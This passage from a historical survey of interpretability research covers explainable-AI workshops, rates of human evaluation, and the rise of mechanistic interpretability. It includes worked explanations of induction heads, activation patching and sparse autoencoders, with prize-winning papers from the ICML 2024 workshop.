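The interviewees gave several reasons for this. Explanations often disagreed with what experts believed, sometimes because the model had picked up a correlation that was not causal, and organizations did not want to show customers such explanations. Some explanations took too long to compute while a user waited. Others could leak private information about the model or its data. Many organizations also had no clear idea what they wanted explanations for. One research scientist said that explainability was "strongly advised and marketed by higher-ups", and some organizations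 came to treat it as a formality.

Most of the organizations that already used explanations belonged to the Partnership on AI, a non-profit group that studies good practice. Two of the study's lead researchers worked there or had ties to it. Companies that join such a group are probably more interested in transparency than the average company. If even they rarely explained decisions to the people affected, other companies probably did so less often.

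### The turn in the workshops

The shift from proposing explanations to testing them was under way by the third WHI, in 2018. The *Proceedings of the 2018 ICML Workshop on Human Interpretability in Machine Learning* (2018) list 17 papers. About half still offered new methods or applied existing ones, such as decision trees built from neural networks or explanations of the form "this and not that". Several others examined existing explanations. David Alvarez-Melis and Tommi Jaakkola wrote about the robustness of interpretability methods, and Sara Hooker, Kim and others proposed a benchmark for them. Junghoon Seo and colleagues analysed methods that clean up gradient maps by adding noise to the image, and showed that one of them does not depend on the gradient.

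Tests on people were rarer. Wortman Vaughan and Wallach presented a paper with Ming Yin on whether people trust a model more when they are told how accurate it is. A case study of fraud detection applied explanations in a working setting. The day ended with a panel called "Machine Learning that Matters Now", with Wallach, Rudin and Martin Wattenberg among the participants.

The organizers of the fifth WHI, at ICML 2020, announced a special focus on "Interpretability in Practice" in their call for papers. They asked for work on the needs of particular groups, including lawyers, policymakers, finance experts and medical professionals, and for experiences of using interpretability at scale. Bhatt and Xiang had joined the organizing team, which already included their co-author Weller. Three of the five invited speakers came from law, policy or regulation: Mason Kortz of Harvard Law School, Sandra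 Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute, and Li Xuchun of the Monetary Authority of Singapore. The other two were Doshi-Velez and the statistician Donald Rubin.

The same month, *Machine Learning Explainability for External Stakeholders* (Bhatt, Andrus and colleagues, 2020) described a private day-long meeting of academics, industry experts, legal scholars and policymakers. They met to agree on a common language and to learn why explanations so seldom reached people outside the companies that made them, the problem the interviews had uncovered a year earlier.

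WHI did not continue as an annual ICML workshop after 2020, but NeurIPS hosted related workshops, Human-Centric Machine Learning in 2019 and Human-Centered AI in 2021 and 2022. Researchers studying whether explanations helped people could take part in these, but their topic was one of many.

### How many papers test explanations on people

Workshops may give an exaggerated picture of how far a field has changed, because they attract people who care about its subject. For *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) worked with a librarian to search a large database of the wider literature, and found 18,254 papers on explainable or interpretable AI. They read the 253 whose titles or abstracts contained phrases such as "user evaluation" or "human experiment". After they removed 16 that were off topic, they found that 128 had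 tested an explanation on people, or 0.7% of the total.

The true share is almost certainly higher. The search required "human" or "user" just before a word such as "test", "feedback" or "interview", and its list omitted "user study", probably the most common term. The abstracts of Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues and of Kaur and colleagues describe experiments on people but use none of the required phrases, so the search would have missed them. It also excluded workshop papers, so it can't measure the share at WHI itself.

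All but one of the smaller surveys that Suh and colleagues cite give higher figures. The exception, by Tim Miller and colleagues, found no tests on people among 23 papers from a 2017 IJCAI workshop on explainable AI. Lindsay Wells and Tomasz Bednarz found that 8 of 25 papers on explaining reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error, included tests with users. Meike Nauta and colleagues examined 300 papers from leading conferences and found that about one in five had evaluated the method with users, while one in three offered only anecdotal evidence.

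One in five is the better estimate for leading conferences, because Nauta and colleagues surveyed papers directly instead of relying on a few phrases to find the tests. For the wider literature, Suh and colleagues calculated that the share would be only 7% even if they had missed nine out of ten tests. By either estimate, most researchers who proposed an explanation method did not test whether it helped anyone.

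Some of the tests were weak. Of the 128 papers, 13 did not report how many people took part. Many used students in place of doctors, pilots or security experts, and some had only two or three experts. Others compared the explanation with one that contained obvious mistakes, or simply asked participants whether they found the explanation explainable. Herman had warned in 2017 that such questions favor persuasive explanations. Kaur and colleagues' survey is a harder test because it includes false explanations, and participants can fail by being satisfied with them.

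## Scattered workshops and a separate mechanistic community, 2020–2023

WHI met for the last time in July 2020, and the first mechanistic interpretability workshop took place at ICML in July 2024. ICML or NeurIPS hosted at least one interpretability workshop every year from 2020 to 2023, but most had a narrower subject than WHI, and only the healthcare workshop met more than once in those years.

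| Date | Workshop | Conference | What the organizers asked for | Outside the subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 July 2020 | XXAI | ICML | Explanations beyond classifiers and heatmaps | More heatmaps for image classifiers |
| 23 July 2021 | Theory and criticism of explainable AI | ICML | Definitions, limits and new uses | Routine use of existing methods |
| July 2021, 2022 and 2023 | Interpretable Machine Learning in Healthcare | ICML | Models and explanations for medicine | Work with no medical use |
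| 14 December 2021 | Explainable AI for debugging | NeurIPS | Help for developers | Explanations for people who don't know the model |
| 16 December 2023 | XAI in Action | NeurIPS | Applications in medicine, law, science and other fields | Methods with no use in view |
| December 2023 | ATTRIB | NeurIPS | Causes of a model's behaviour | Explanations for end users |

The last column is an inference from the announcements, and reviewers were often more generous than the announcements suggest.

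XXAI met the day after the last WHI and involved some of the same people. Partnership on AI's *Multistakeholder Approaches to Explainable Machine Learning* (2020) reports that both workshops accepted the paper by Bhatt and colleagues on explanations for people outside the company. According to ICML, XXAI's organizers also wanted researchers to use explanations to improve and verify models. One poster listed in ICML's *Poster Session 2* (2020) used them to find and unlearn spurious correlations in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

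The 2021 theory workshop was more critical than the previous year's discussion. In an abstract published by ICML, its organizers complained that explainable AI had no theoretical definition and no settled way to check whether an explanation is correct. They called the study of networks' internal mechanisms "a compelling yet controversial topic", which is close to what mechanistic researchers were already working on. Rudin, Doshi-Velez and Müller gave invited talks. A paper by Felix Biessmann and a colleague, indexed in *Workshop on Theoretic Foundation, Criticism, and Application Trend of Explainable AI* (2021), states in its title that quality metrics with and without humans in the loop "are not correlated". If that holds widely, tests without people may be a poor substitute for tests with them. The same index includes a paper on defending networks against attack, so the organizers did not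 enforce their theme strictly.

The healthcare workshop met on the same Friday, with 39 papers listed in its programme, ICML's *Interpretable Machine Learning in Healthcare*. In one of them, Jesse Kim, Helen Zhou and Zachary Lipton compared saliency maps of chest X-rays with the places where radiologists looked. Others had little to do with explanation, such as one on a network for outlining structures in medical images. The workshop was stricter about medical relevance than about explanation. The 2023 edition accepted work on explainable AI "if an application to medical data is foreseeable", according to IMLH's *Call for Papers*, so a study of how a language model handles grammar would have needed a foreseeable medical use.

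The NeurIPS debugging workshop, XAI4Debugging (2021), focused on the engineers who build models, the group that Bhatt and colleagues had found received most explanations. It lists 20 papers. Yona presented the critique of saliency tests described earlier, and Adebayo gave a talk on why post-hoc explanations often fail to reveal that a model relies on the wrong signal. Omer Antverg and Yonatan Belinkov spoke about interpreting and controlling BERT, a language model from Google, through individual neurons, work that would have suited a mechanistic workshop, but there was none at the time.

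By 2023 the organizers of XAI in Action thought there were so many explanation methods that it had become unclear what each was for. They asked for applications of these methods in fields such as healthcare, auditing and law. Two of the organizers, Suraj Srinivas and Michal Moshkovitz, also organized the broader Interpretable AI workshop at NeurIPS 2024.

Mechanistic researchers were better represented at ATTRIB, the other NeurIPS workshop that month. The website for its second edition, ATTRIB (2024), describes the workshop's topic as how much of a model's behaviour comes from its training data, algorithm, architecture or scale. Neel Nanda, who later helped organize the first mechanistic workshop, and Arthur Conmy each had three papers at the 2023 workshop, according to NeurIPS's *Attributing Model Behavior at Scale (ATTRIB)*. Hoagy Cunningham, Lee Sharkey and three others also presented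 a paper, probably *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, which the same five people wrote.

ICML and NeurIPS had neither a general interpretability workshop in these years that would consider papers on rule lists, user studies and circuits on equal terms, nor a workshop devoted to mechanistic work. *Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop Happening at ICML 2024* described the 2024 meeting as the first academic workshop on mechanistic interpretability. The conferences' listings don't show whether anyone had proposed one earlier and been turned down.

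### A home in language research

Throughout this period, researchers who studied language models met regularly at BlackboxNLP, a workshop held at natural language processing (NLP) conferences. The first, at EMNLP in 2018, received 75 submissions, and more than 600 people signed up to attend (Alishahi, Chrupała and Linzen, 2019, *Analyzing and Interpreting Neural Networks for NLP*). The 2025 mechanistic workshop at NeurIPS drew about as many people.

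The organizers wanted to know what a network represents and computes, and many of the papers used probing. For example, to choose "are" over "is" in "The keys to the cabinet are on the table," a language model has to keep track of whether the subject is singular or plural, even though "cabinet" comes between "keys" and the verb. A researcher can record the network's activations after each word and train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict the subject's number from them. If the probe does well on new sentences, the activations contain that information.

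Mario Giulianelli and colleagues won the best-paper award for taking this a step further. When the probe got the answer wrong, they adjusted the activations in the direction that would correct it:

h_new = h − η × ∂E/∂h

Here h is the list of activations, E is the probe's error, and η is the step size. Alishahi and colleagues report that the adjustment also improved the language model's own predictions. This is stronger evidence than a good probe score because it suggests that the network uses the information the probe found.

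Another paper at the workshop showed why the score alone is weak evidence. Kelly Zhang and Samuel Bowman found that probes could identify parts of speech quite accurately from an untrained network with random weights. The network's activations still differed according to which words were nearby, and the probe could learn for itself that "cabinet" is a noun. Adebayo and colleagues published their test of saliency maps on scrambled networks in the same year. In 2025, Heap and colleagues found the same problem when they tried sparse autoencoders on language models with random weights.

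In 2020 the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) also gave the subject a track at its main conference. Chai and the two other programme chairs wrote in *The first call for papers is out* that papers on interpreting and analysing models would "get a home at ACL 2020". ACL 2020's *General Conference Statistics* (2020) reports 95 submissions to the track and 29 acceptances, or 30.5%. Interpretability papers did slightly better than average, since the rate for the whole conference was 25.2%, or 22.7% counting papers withdrawn or rejected without review, which the statistics list separately from the tracks.

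Papers in that track appeared in the permanent proceedings, unlike most ICML workshop papers, so researchers working on language had little need for WHI. The track did not help people studying image networks, where mechanistic interpretability started.

### Where "mechanistic" came from

Chris Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability". *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024), the main source for the term's history, traces its first public use to the Circuits thread, a series of articles that OpenAI researchers published in the online journal Distill between March 2020 and April 2021. In the first article, Olah and colleagues set out to "understand the mechanistic implementations of neurons in terms of their weights". They studied image classifiers and looked for circuits, groups of connected neurons that together carry out a task.

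Olah has since confirmed that the word "mechanistic" was meant to set this work apart from saliency maps. In 2020, most people at ICML who heard "interpretability" would have thought of heatmaps over photographs, and tests like those of Adebayo and colleagues had made heatmaps look unreliable. A new name signalled that circuit research did not share the heatmaps' faults.

Several of the researchers then moved to Anthropic, an AI company, and in 2021 began a second series, the Transformer Circuits thread, on language models. In it they defined mechanistic interpretability as reverse engineering and compared it to recovering readable source code from a compiled program.

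### An induction head

The best-known result from that series is the induction head, which Catherine Olsson and colleagues described in 2022. Saphra and Wiegreffe use it as their example of a mechanistic explanation. In their example, a model given the sequence ABABA has to predict the next token (a word or part of a word), which would naturally be B.

A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, keeps a list of activations for each token in the text. Components called attention heads copy information from one position to another. A head gives each position a weight, and positions with more weight contribute more to what it copies. Two heads in different layers can together produce the B:

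1. At every position, a head in an earlier layer adds information about the token just before. The activations at each B now include the fact that an A preceded it.
2. At the last A, the induction head compares the current token with this added information. The positions that match are the two Bs, because each of them follows an A.
3. The induction head gives those positions most of the weight and copies their token forward, which raises the score for B.

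To turn matches into weights, a head uses the formula

weight of position j = e^(s_j) / Σ e^(s_k)

where s_j is the match score of position j and the sum runs over all positions up to the current one. The scores below are invented.

| Position | Token | Preceding token | Match score | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | none | 0 | 0.01 |
| 2 | B | A | 4 | 0.49 |
| 3 | A | B | 0 | 0.01 |
| 4 | B | A | 4 | 0.49 |
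| 5 | A | B | 0 | 0.01 |

About 97% of the weight falls on the Bs. This does not depend on what A and B are, so the same two heads can continue a pattern that never occurred in the training data. In a news article, they could help a model predict an unusual surname the second time the person's first name appears.

The model's output alone would not establish this explanation. On ABABA, the much simpler rule "repeat the token before the last one" also gives B. The sequence ABCA distinguishes the two explanations, since the induction head raises the score for B and the simpler rule gives C. But even if the model answers B, that doesn't identify which components are responsible. To find out, a researcher can remove the earlier head's contribution and check whether the induction head stops matching and the score for B falls.

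Some researchers call an explanation mechanistic only if it gives a complete causal path from input to output. Here, that path would also have to include how the model recognizes that ABABA is a repeating pattern and how it gets from the copied information to the final prediction. By that standard, the induction head is only one part of an explanation. Saphra and Wiegreffe note that most early mechanistic work would also fail this standard, and that few people have adopted it.

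### Four meanings of one word

As more people took up the term, its meaning loosened. Saphra and Wiegreffe distinguish four uses:

- a narrow technical one, for research that finds causal mechanisms inside a network;
- a broad technical one, for any research that describes a network's internals, including its weights or activations;
- a narrow cultural one, for any research by members of the mechanistic interpretability community;
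- a broad cultural one, for all research on AI interpretability, especially of language models.

The difference shows when one applies them to particular pieces of work:

| Work | Finds causes inside the network | Describes the internals | Comes from the mechanistic community | Is AI interpretability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Giulianelli and colleagues' adjusted activations | Arguably | Yes | No | Yes |
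| A probe with no intervention | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| LIME | No | No | No | Yes |

The narrow cultural use is the oddest, because it classifies papers by who wrote them rather than by their content. It also explains some otherwise puzzling classifications. In activation patching, researchers run a model on two inputs, copy some activations from one run into the other, and see whether the output changes. In a popular 2022 guide, Nanda counted this technique as mechanistic and credited it to ROME, a paper on editing facts in language models, but put ROME itself outside mechanistic interpretability. Other researchers had already applied the technique to neural networks in 2020. Nanda did not strictly define mechanistic interpretability in the guide, and described it as a field that "feels distinct" in its culture and research taste. Jacob Andreas, who studies language models at MIT, suspected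 that the distinction was mainly one of "the authors' social network".

The original contrast has also faded, since mechanistic researchers now use gradient-based attribution, the technique behind many saliency maps. Some researchers have tried to restore a stricter meaning. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, for example, would reserve the term for explanations that are causal and falsifiable and that describe the model itself. That definition would exclude much of what people now present as mechanistic work, so it seems unlikely to catch on.

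### How two communities came to study the same models

Saphra and Wiegreffe call the split a historical accident. Circuit analysis was a departure from the usual methods in computer vision. Excitement about models such as GPT-3 then drew its researchers to language, where others had been probing activations, examining attention heads and studying single neurons since about 2016. Machine-learning researchers at the time paid little attention to that literature. By Saphra's count, ICML 2020 papers citing the main computer-vision conference outnumbered those citing any ACL conference by more than three to one.

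Many of the newcomers came from outside language research, and some from outside machine learning, because they believed that advanced AI could threaten human survival and that understanding models would reduce the danger. From 2021, the MATS training programme brought in more of them. Until mid-2023 they shared most of their results on blogs and on the forums LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, talked on Discord and Slack, and met at invitation-only workshops, including one at MIT in 2023. Many language researchers didn't know this community existed, and new mechanistic researchers often learned the field from guides whose reading lists began with work from 2021 or 2022.

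When the two groups did meet, the language researchers complained that the mechanistic researchers were repeating their work. In 2023 Belinkov, a founder of BlackboxNLP, criticized a paper on controlling language models through their activations for ignoring "a large body of work" from the previous five years, including better baselines. Andreas joked that it was the time of year "when we reinvent probing again".

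Saphra and Wiegreffe have a stake in this argument. Both reviewed for BlackboxNLP, and they cite their own papers among the neglected ones, although they discussed the article with Olah and Nanda before publishing it. Their examples are still persuasive. Sparse coding of language representations, for instance, goes back to at least 2018, and with sparse autoencoders, as with probing before them, researchers have to show that the model uses what the method finds. But the mechanistic researchers also went beyond earlier work. Earlier studies had described what single attention heads do, and the work on induction heads was an advance because it explained how two heads work together. Saphra and Wiegreffe also grant that mechanistic papers on attention more often tested their claims by intervening in the model.

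### Why mechanistic researchers stayed outside, and what changed in 2023

Some mechanistic researchers doubted that they should publish at all, because they feared that a better understanding of neural networks would help companies build more powerful ones before anyone knew how to make them safe. Early in 2023, people worried about AI safety discussed H3, a new language-model architecture, on Twitter as a capability advance that had come out of interpretability. Its designers had tested it on small tasks modelled on induction heads. According to a comment on *Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, this prompted Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan to write a post asking whether to publish. The case study concludes that most good interpretability research should stay unpublished, although it describes H3 as unlikely to speed up AI progress much.

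Replies to Hobbhahn and Chan's *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research* were divided. One commenter argued that understanding a network, aligning it and improving it are "all one tech tree", so any insight good enough to help with safety would also help with capabilities. By the same reasoning, current results were harmless because they could not yet help with either. Another commenter thought that seeking prestige from people who build more capable AI was "drinking from a poisoned well", because those people would reward the most dangerous work.

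Others favored publishing. One commenter pointed out that very few people worked on interpretability and very many on capabilities, so a published result would speed up interpretability far more. Another compared interpretability tools to cars and software libraries, which got better because thousands of people used them and made small changes. A mathematician at the University of Melbourne wanted to recruit academics and their students "aggressively", because they would publish something anyway and it might as well be interpretability research.

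Some people kept results private for fear of helping capabilities research. Those who chose a blog over a conference probably did so more out of convenience and habit, since engineers at AI companies can read a public blog post as easily as a paper. One commenter thought interpretability researchers published too few conference papers and perhaps too many blog posts. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, ACL's preprint policy also discouraged these researchers from publishing at its venues. ACL has since dropped the policy.

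The first mechanistic papers at major academic conferences appeared in 2023 at ICLR, another large machine-learning conference. Nanda and colleagues analyzed a small transformer that had learned to add numbers on a scale where the total returns to zero after 112, and found that it used trigonometry. Kevin Wang and colleagues traced a circuit of 26 attention heads in GPT-2 small, an early language model. Together, the heads pick out the name that has appeared only once, so that the model can complete a sentence such as "When Ann and Tom went to the café, Tom handed a menu to" with "Ann".

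The language researchers also engaged with the newcomers. *BlackboxNLP Analyzing and Interpreting Neural Networks for NLP* (Belinkov, Hao et al., 2023) listed "mechanistic interpretability and reverse engineering of neural computations" among the workshop's topics. The organizers accepted 46 of 66 submissions and chose a paper by Nanda, Andrew Lee and Martin Wattenberg for one of the talks. The day ended with a panel on mechanistic interpretability, where Nanda conceded that mechanistic researchers had started to engage with general machine-learning conferences but not with the specialist language venues.

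By then, many language researchers were calling their own work mechanistic. Saphra and Wiegreffe attribute this partly to incentives. Students were excited about the term, and charities linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources, had given millions of dollars in grants for mechanistic research. Someone who had been probing language models since 2018 could now attract students and funding by calling that work mechanistic.

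## The first mechanistic interpretability workshop, ICML 2024

ICML held its first mechanistic interpretability workshop in Vienna on 27 July 2024. In the call for papers (ICML, 2024), the organizers described "relatively separate threads of work in industry and academia", each with slightly different notation and terminology. They wanted to bring the two groups together. David Bau, a professor at Northeastern University, gave the opening talk, Olah of Anthropic gave the last one remotely, and Saphra sat on the panel.

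The organizers invited papers on new techniques and tests of old ones, close studies of single neurons or circuits, automation, practical applications, and basic questions about how networks represent information. They also welcomed negative results, software and tutorials. Unlike the 2026 organizers, they refused papers that a peer-reviewed conference had already accepted.

The call also listed doubts about the field. Critics said that mechanistic researchers picked convenient toy tasks, so the organizers asked whether anyone could confirm an explanation by using it on a real problem, such as preventing jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its rules). They wanted cases where mechanistic methods beat simpler ones, such as probes or further training, in a "fair fight". They warned of "interpretability illusions", which are convincing but spurious explanations, and asked whether popular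 techniques had undiscovered illusions. They also asked whether circuits and features were the right way to think about models.

Of the 93 accepted papers, three won prizes of $1,000, $500 and $250, and two received honorable mentions. Four of these five papers use or criticize either activation patching, which tests whether a part of a network affects its output, or sparse autoencoders, which suggest what the network's activations mean. Both methods feature heavily in the workshop's call for papers.

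### Activation patching, step by step

*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) uses subject-verb agreement to explain patching. After "The manager", a language model should score "is" higher than "are", and subtracting the score for "are" from the score for "is" measures how much higher. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether one attention head carries the information that the subject is singular (the scores below are invented).

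1. Clean run. The researcher runs the model on "The manager" and stores its activations. The difference is 3, so the model prefers "is".
2. Corrupted run. The researcher runs the model on "The managers". The difference is −2, so the model prefers "are".
3. Patched run. The researcher runs the model on "The managers" again, but replaces the head's activations with those stored from the clean run. The model computes everything after that head as usual. The difference is now 2.

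The fraction of the effect that the head recovers is

(patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted) = (2 − (−2)) / (3 − (−2)) = 0.8

If patching another head only raises the difference from −2 to −1.5, patching it recovers 10% of the effect, and that head probably matters much less. The choice of corrupted sentence determines what the experiment can show. "The managers" changes only the subject's number, so this experiment can't show how the model knows that a verb should come next.

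Researchers also patch in the other direction, putting a corrupted activation into the clean run to see how much of the preference disappears. If they don't have a suitable corrupted sentence, they can set the activation to zero or to its average over many texts, but the model may never produce either value. For example, if the activations of two neurons always lie on a circle, their average is at the centre, which is not on the circle.

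### Causes that patching can miss

Mueller, who received an honorable mention, argued that these experiments rest on a theory of causation with known problems. On this theory, which the philosopher David Lewis developed, an event depends on a cause if the event would not have happened without it. One problem arises when an event has two causes, each sufficient on its own. If Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and either rock alone would have broken it, the theory seems to imply that neither rock broke it.

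Suppose that two heads both signal the subject's number, and that one "singular" signal is enough to make the model choose "is".

| Run | Signal from head 1 | Signal from head 2 | Score difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | singular | singular | 3 |
| Corrupted | plural | plural | −2 |
| Clean, with head 1 patched | plural | singular | 3 |
| Corrupted, with head 1 patched | singular | plural | 3 |

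Patching the clean run suggests that head 1 does nothing, while patching the corrupted run suggests that it does everything. If the model needed both signals to choose "is", these results would be reversed. Mueller therefore recommended testing in both directions and, where possible, searching over sets of components, though testing every combination would take far too long.

A related problem had already turned up in a real model, GPT-2 small. Its 26-head name circuit includes backup heads that take over when a researcher removes the main ones, so someone who removes one head at a time will find the main heads but miss the backups.

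Mueller also warned that researchers who keep only the components that change a network's output may lose part of the explanation, because a component can affect an intermediate step without much affecting the output. Similarly, if a boulder rolls toward a hiker, who ducks and survives, the boulder caused the ducking and the ducking caused the survival, but the hiker would also have survived without the boulder.

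Mueller found an example in Pythia 70M, a small language model. An earlier circuit for continuing numbered lists contained a feature that promotes the next item, but nothing in the circuit fed into it. Mueller looked for what activated that feature, instead of what changed the model's answer, and found a sequence in which features in the first layer detect particular numbers, features in the next layer detect lists of numbers, and later ones detect lists in increasing order. The search also found features for citations, probably only because the test texts contained many citations. Keeping every local cause would soon make a circuit too large to read.

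The evidence for these warnings is uneven. Backup heads are well documented, but Mueller conceded that nobody had yet found fully redundant causes in a large language model. The effects of several components usually add up, in which case patching can detect each one.

### Testing published circuits

*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024), which won third prize, used patching to check circuits that other researchers had published. It treated a circuit as a set of connections between components. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues ran each circuit alone by replacing whatever passed through every other connection with activations from a corrupted input.

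One of the circuits completes sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a year later than 73. For the corrupted input, they changed 1973 to 1901, which leaves the sentence almost the same but allows nearly any ending. They then applied three strict tests:

- Equivalence. The circuit should do the task as well as the whole model. Each should therefore outscore the other on about half of the inputs, and Shi and colleagues allowed anything from 40% to 60%.
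- Independence. After they remove the circuit, the performance of the remaining network should be unrelated to that of the whole model.
- Minimality. Every connection should matter. To find out how little a useless connection matters, they added random paths to the circuit and removed connections from those.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two circuits compiled from hand-written programs | Pass | Pass | Pass |
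| Induction, in a small transformer | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Completing Python documentation, in a small transformer | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Picking out a name, in GPT-2 small | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Choosing a later year, in GPT-2 small | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The compiled circuits are a useful check on the tests, because their designers knew exactly how the circuits worked. The two circuits from GPT-2 small, the only model here trained on ordinary text at some scale, failed every test. Shi and colleagues could also remove about half of the connections in the circuit for years, and about a fifth of those in the circuit for names, without making either much less faithful to the model.

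Although they failed, both GPT-2 circuits imitated the model better than random circuits with 90% of the model's connections. A published circuit may therefore identify an important part of the computation even if it is incomplete or larger than necessary.

Shi and colleagues also found a problem with a common argument for circuits, which is that removing one damages performance. In GPT-2 small, replacing all activations with those from the corrupted input did less damage than replacing only the circuit's activations. This didn't happen when they set activations to zero instead, so the result depended on the method of removal. They did not measure how often their equivalence and independence tests would miss a real fault, so passing those tests is weaker evidence than failing them.

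### Superposition and sparse autoencoders

Patching can show that an activation affects a model's output, but not what the activation represents. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. According to the superposition hypothesis, this happens because networks represent more concepts than they have neurons. A layer with 512 neurons has room for only 512 directions at right angles to one another, but it can represent many more concepts if their directions overlap a little and only a few are present at once.

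Suppose a layer has just two numbers and must represent three concepts. It could use three directions, spaced evenly around a circle:

d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), d₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

If only concept 1 is present, with strength 2, the activations are (2, 0). A sparse autoencoder tries to work back from these two numbers to the list of concepts. Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, give the standard version:

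encoder: f = max(0, W_e(x − b_d) + b_e)

decoder: x̂ = W_d f + b_d

loss: ‖x − x̂‖₂ + λ Σ f_i

x is the list of activations, and f is a longer list of feature strengths, where each feature is the autoencoder's candidate for a concept. W_e and W_d are tables of weights, and each column of W_d is one feature's direction. The constants b_d and b_e shift the values. The first part of the loss is the distance between the activations and their reconstruction x̂. The second part, the sparsity penalty, adds up the feature strengths, so training favours explanations that use few features. λ sets how much the penalty counts.

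In the example, the autoencoder could use the three directions as its weights and set the constants to zero. For (2, 0), the encoder computes 2, −1 and −1, then replaces the negative numbers with zero to get f = (2, 0, 0). The decoder returns exactly (2, 0), and with λ = 0.1, the loss is 0.2. But if concepts 1 and 2 are both present with strength 2, the activations are (1, 1.73). The encoder gives (1, 1, 0), the decoder returns (0.5, 0.87), which is half the correct values, and the loss rises to 1.2. This autoencoder therefore works well only if the concepts seldom occur together.

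Researchers train a sparse autoencoder without specifying which concepts its features should represent. They name the features afterwards, usually by looking at the inputs that activate them most. For ordinary language, there is no list of correct concepts to compare the features with.

### Autoencoders for chess and Othello

Karvonen and colleagues, who received an honorable mention, avoided this problem by studying two models, one trained on 16 million human chess games and the other on 20 million randomly generated Othello games. The training data contained only lists of moves, but the chess model still predicted a legal move 99.8% of the time, and earlier work had shown that its activations contain the positions of the pieces. A good autoencoder should therefore find features such as "there is a knight on f3", and a program can check whether it did.

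They trained more than 500 autoencoders for each game and scored them in two ways. For coverage, they found the single feature that best detects each fact about the board and averaged the results. For reconstruction, they took every feature that is right at least 95% of the time about some fact and tested whether these features together could rebuild the board in new games. Both scores run from 0 to 1 and fall when features miss cases or raise false alarms.

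| Method | Chess coverage | Chess reconstruction | Othello coverage | Othello reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder on a model with random weights | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| Autoencoder on the trained model | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Linear probes on the trained model | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The autoencoders did much better at reconstruction than at coverage, likely because a feature may detect a knight on f3 only in certain positions. Such a feature misses too many cases to score well alone, but several of them together can show that the knight is there.

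The comparison with probes is close to the "fair fight" in the call, and the probes, which are simpler, did better. It isn't an entirely even comparison, because researchers train a probe on labelled examples of each fact, whereas the autoencoder gets no labels. But someone who already knows what to look for would do better with a probe. Sparse autoencoders also did poorly in later steering benchmarks, and some teams cut back their work on them in 2025.

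Karvonen and colleagues proposed an improvement to training as well. The usual penalty costs the same for one feature of strength 2 as for two features of strength 1, although the first explanation is shorter. They replaced the penalty with

λ Σ f_i^p

and lowered p from 1 to 0.2 during training. At p = 0.2, the single feature costs about 1.15 and the pair costs 2, so the autoencoder has a reason to prefer the single feature. Starting at 0.2 would be simpler, but training then tends to get stuck on a poor solution. Autoencoders trained this way did about as well as a newer design, the gated autoencoder, which needs 50% more computation each time it runs.

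The scoring method has lasted better than the enthusiasm for any one autoencoder design. Unlike many of the scores that Heap and colleagues tested in 2025, it clearly separates trained models from ones with random weights, probably because it compares features with known facts. *From States to Dynamics* (2026), a paper on detecting illegal moves in an Othello model, still uses it. The paper notes that its eight autoencoders, at their default settings, used from about 33 to 1,808 features at a time, so a difference in score could come from sparsity rather than design. It therefore holds sparsity fixed when comparing them.

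Karvonen and colleagues acknowledged that their scores cover only two games, and only the facts that researchers think to list. They did not show that the features have a practical use.

### Reading an activation through its inputs

Huang, Panwar and colleagues (2024), in *InversionView*, took another approach to what activations mean, and won second prize. If an activation stays nearly the same when "John is on leave today" becomes "John has a cute dog", it can't contain much about leave or dogs. It may contain the fact that the subject is John. They therefore defined the information in an activation z by the set of inputs that produce something close to it:

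{x : D(f(x), z) ≤ ε}

Here f(x) is the activation that input x produces at the same place in the network, D is a measure of distance, and ε is a threshold, usually 0.1. There are too many possible inputs to check one by one, so Huang and colleagues trained a second model, the decoder, to generate inputs that might have produced a given activation. They ran each generated input through the original network and measured how far its activation was from z. A person then looked for what the inputs with activations close to z had in common.

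They first tried this on a small transformer that counts how often a letter occurs in a string, with 99.53% accuracy. At one point in the network, strings with three or four g's produced similar activations. One step later, only strings with three g's did, so the network now represented the count more precisely. In the next layer, strings with three of any letter had similar activations, because the network had kept the count and largely discarded which letter it was, which it no longer needed.

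Another small transformer added three-digit numbers with 98.01% accuracy, and InversionView showed why it sometimes failed. The first digit of 345 + 258 depends on the carry from 5 + 8, which raises the sum of the middle digits from 9 to 10 and so produces a second carry. The model did not reliably pass the first carry along, and Huang and colleagues found that this accounted for all its mistakes.

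They also applied the method to the 26 heads in GPT-2 small and disagreed with the earlier interpretation of only three of them. The method saved much of the work of designing a separate patching experiment for each guess, but they still used patching to confirm their explanations of the counting and addition models.

The method leaves some important choices to the researcher. Huang and colleagues adjusted ε until the inputs showed a coherent pattern, which could make an activation seem tidier than it is. The decoder might also leave out some kinds of input, leading people to read too much into what the rest have in common. Huang and colleagues checked for this in one case study by listing the possible inputs, but nobody could do that for ordinary text. The largest model they studied was GPT-2 XL, with 1.5 billion parameters, and they examined only some of the heads it uses to recall facts.

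### The geometry of concepts

The first prize went to Park, Choe and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*. They asked how a model represents the fact that dogs are mammals and mammals are animals. Their theory concerns only the model's last step, in which it combines a vector ℓ, a list of numbers representing the text so far, with a vector g(y) for each possible next token y:

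probability of y ∝ exp(ℓ · g(y))

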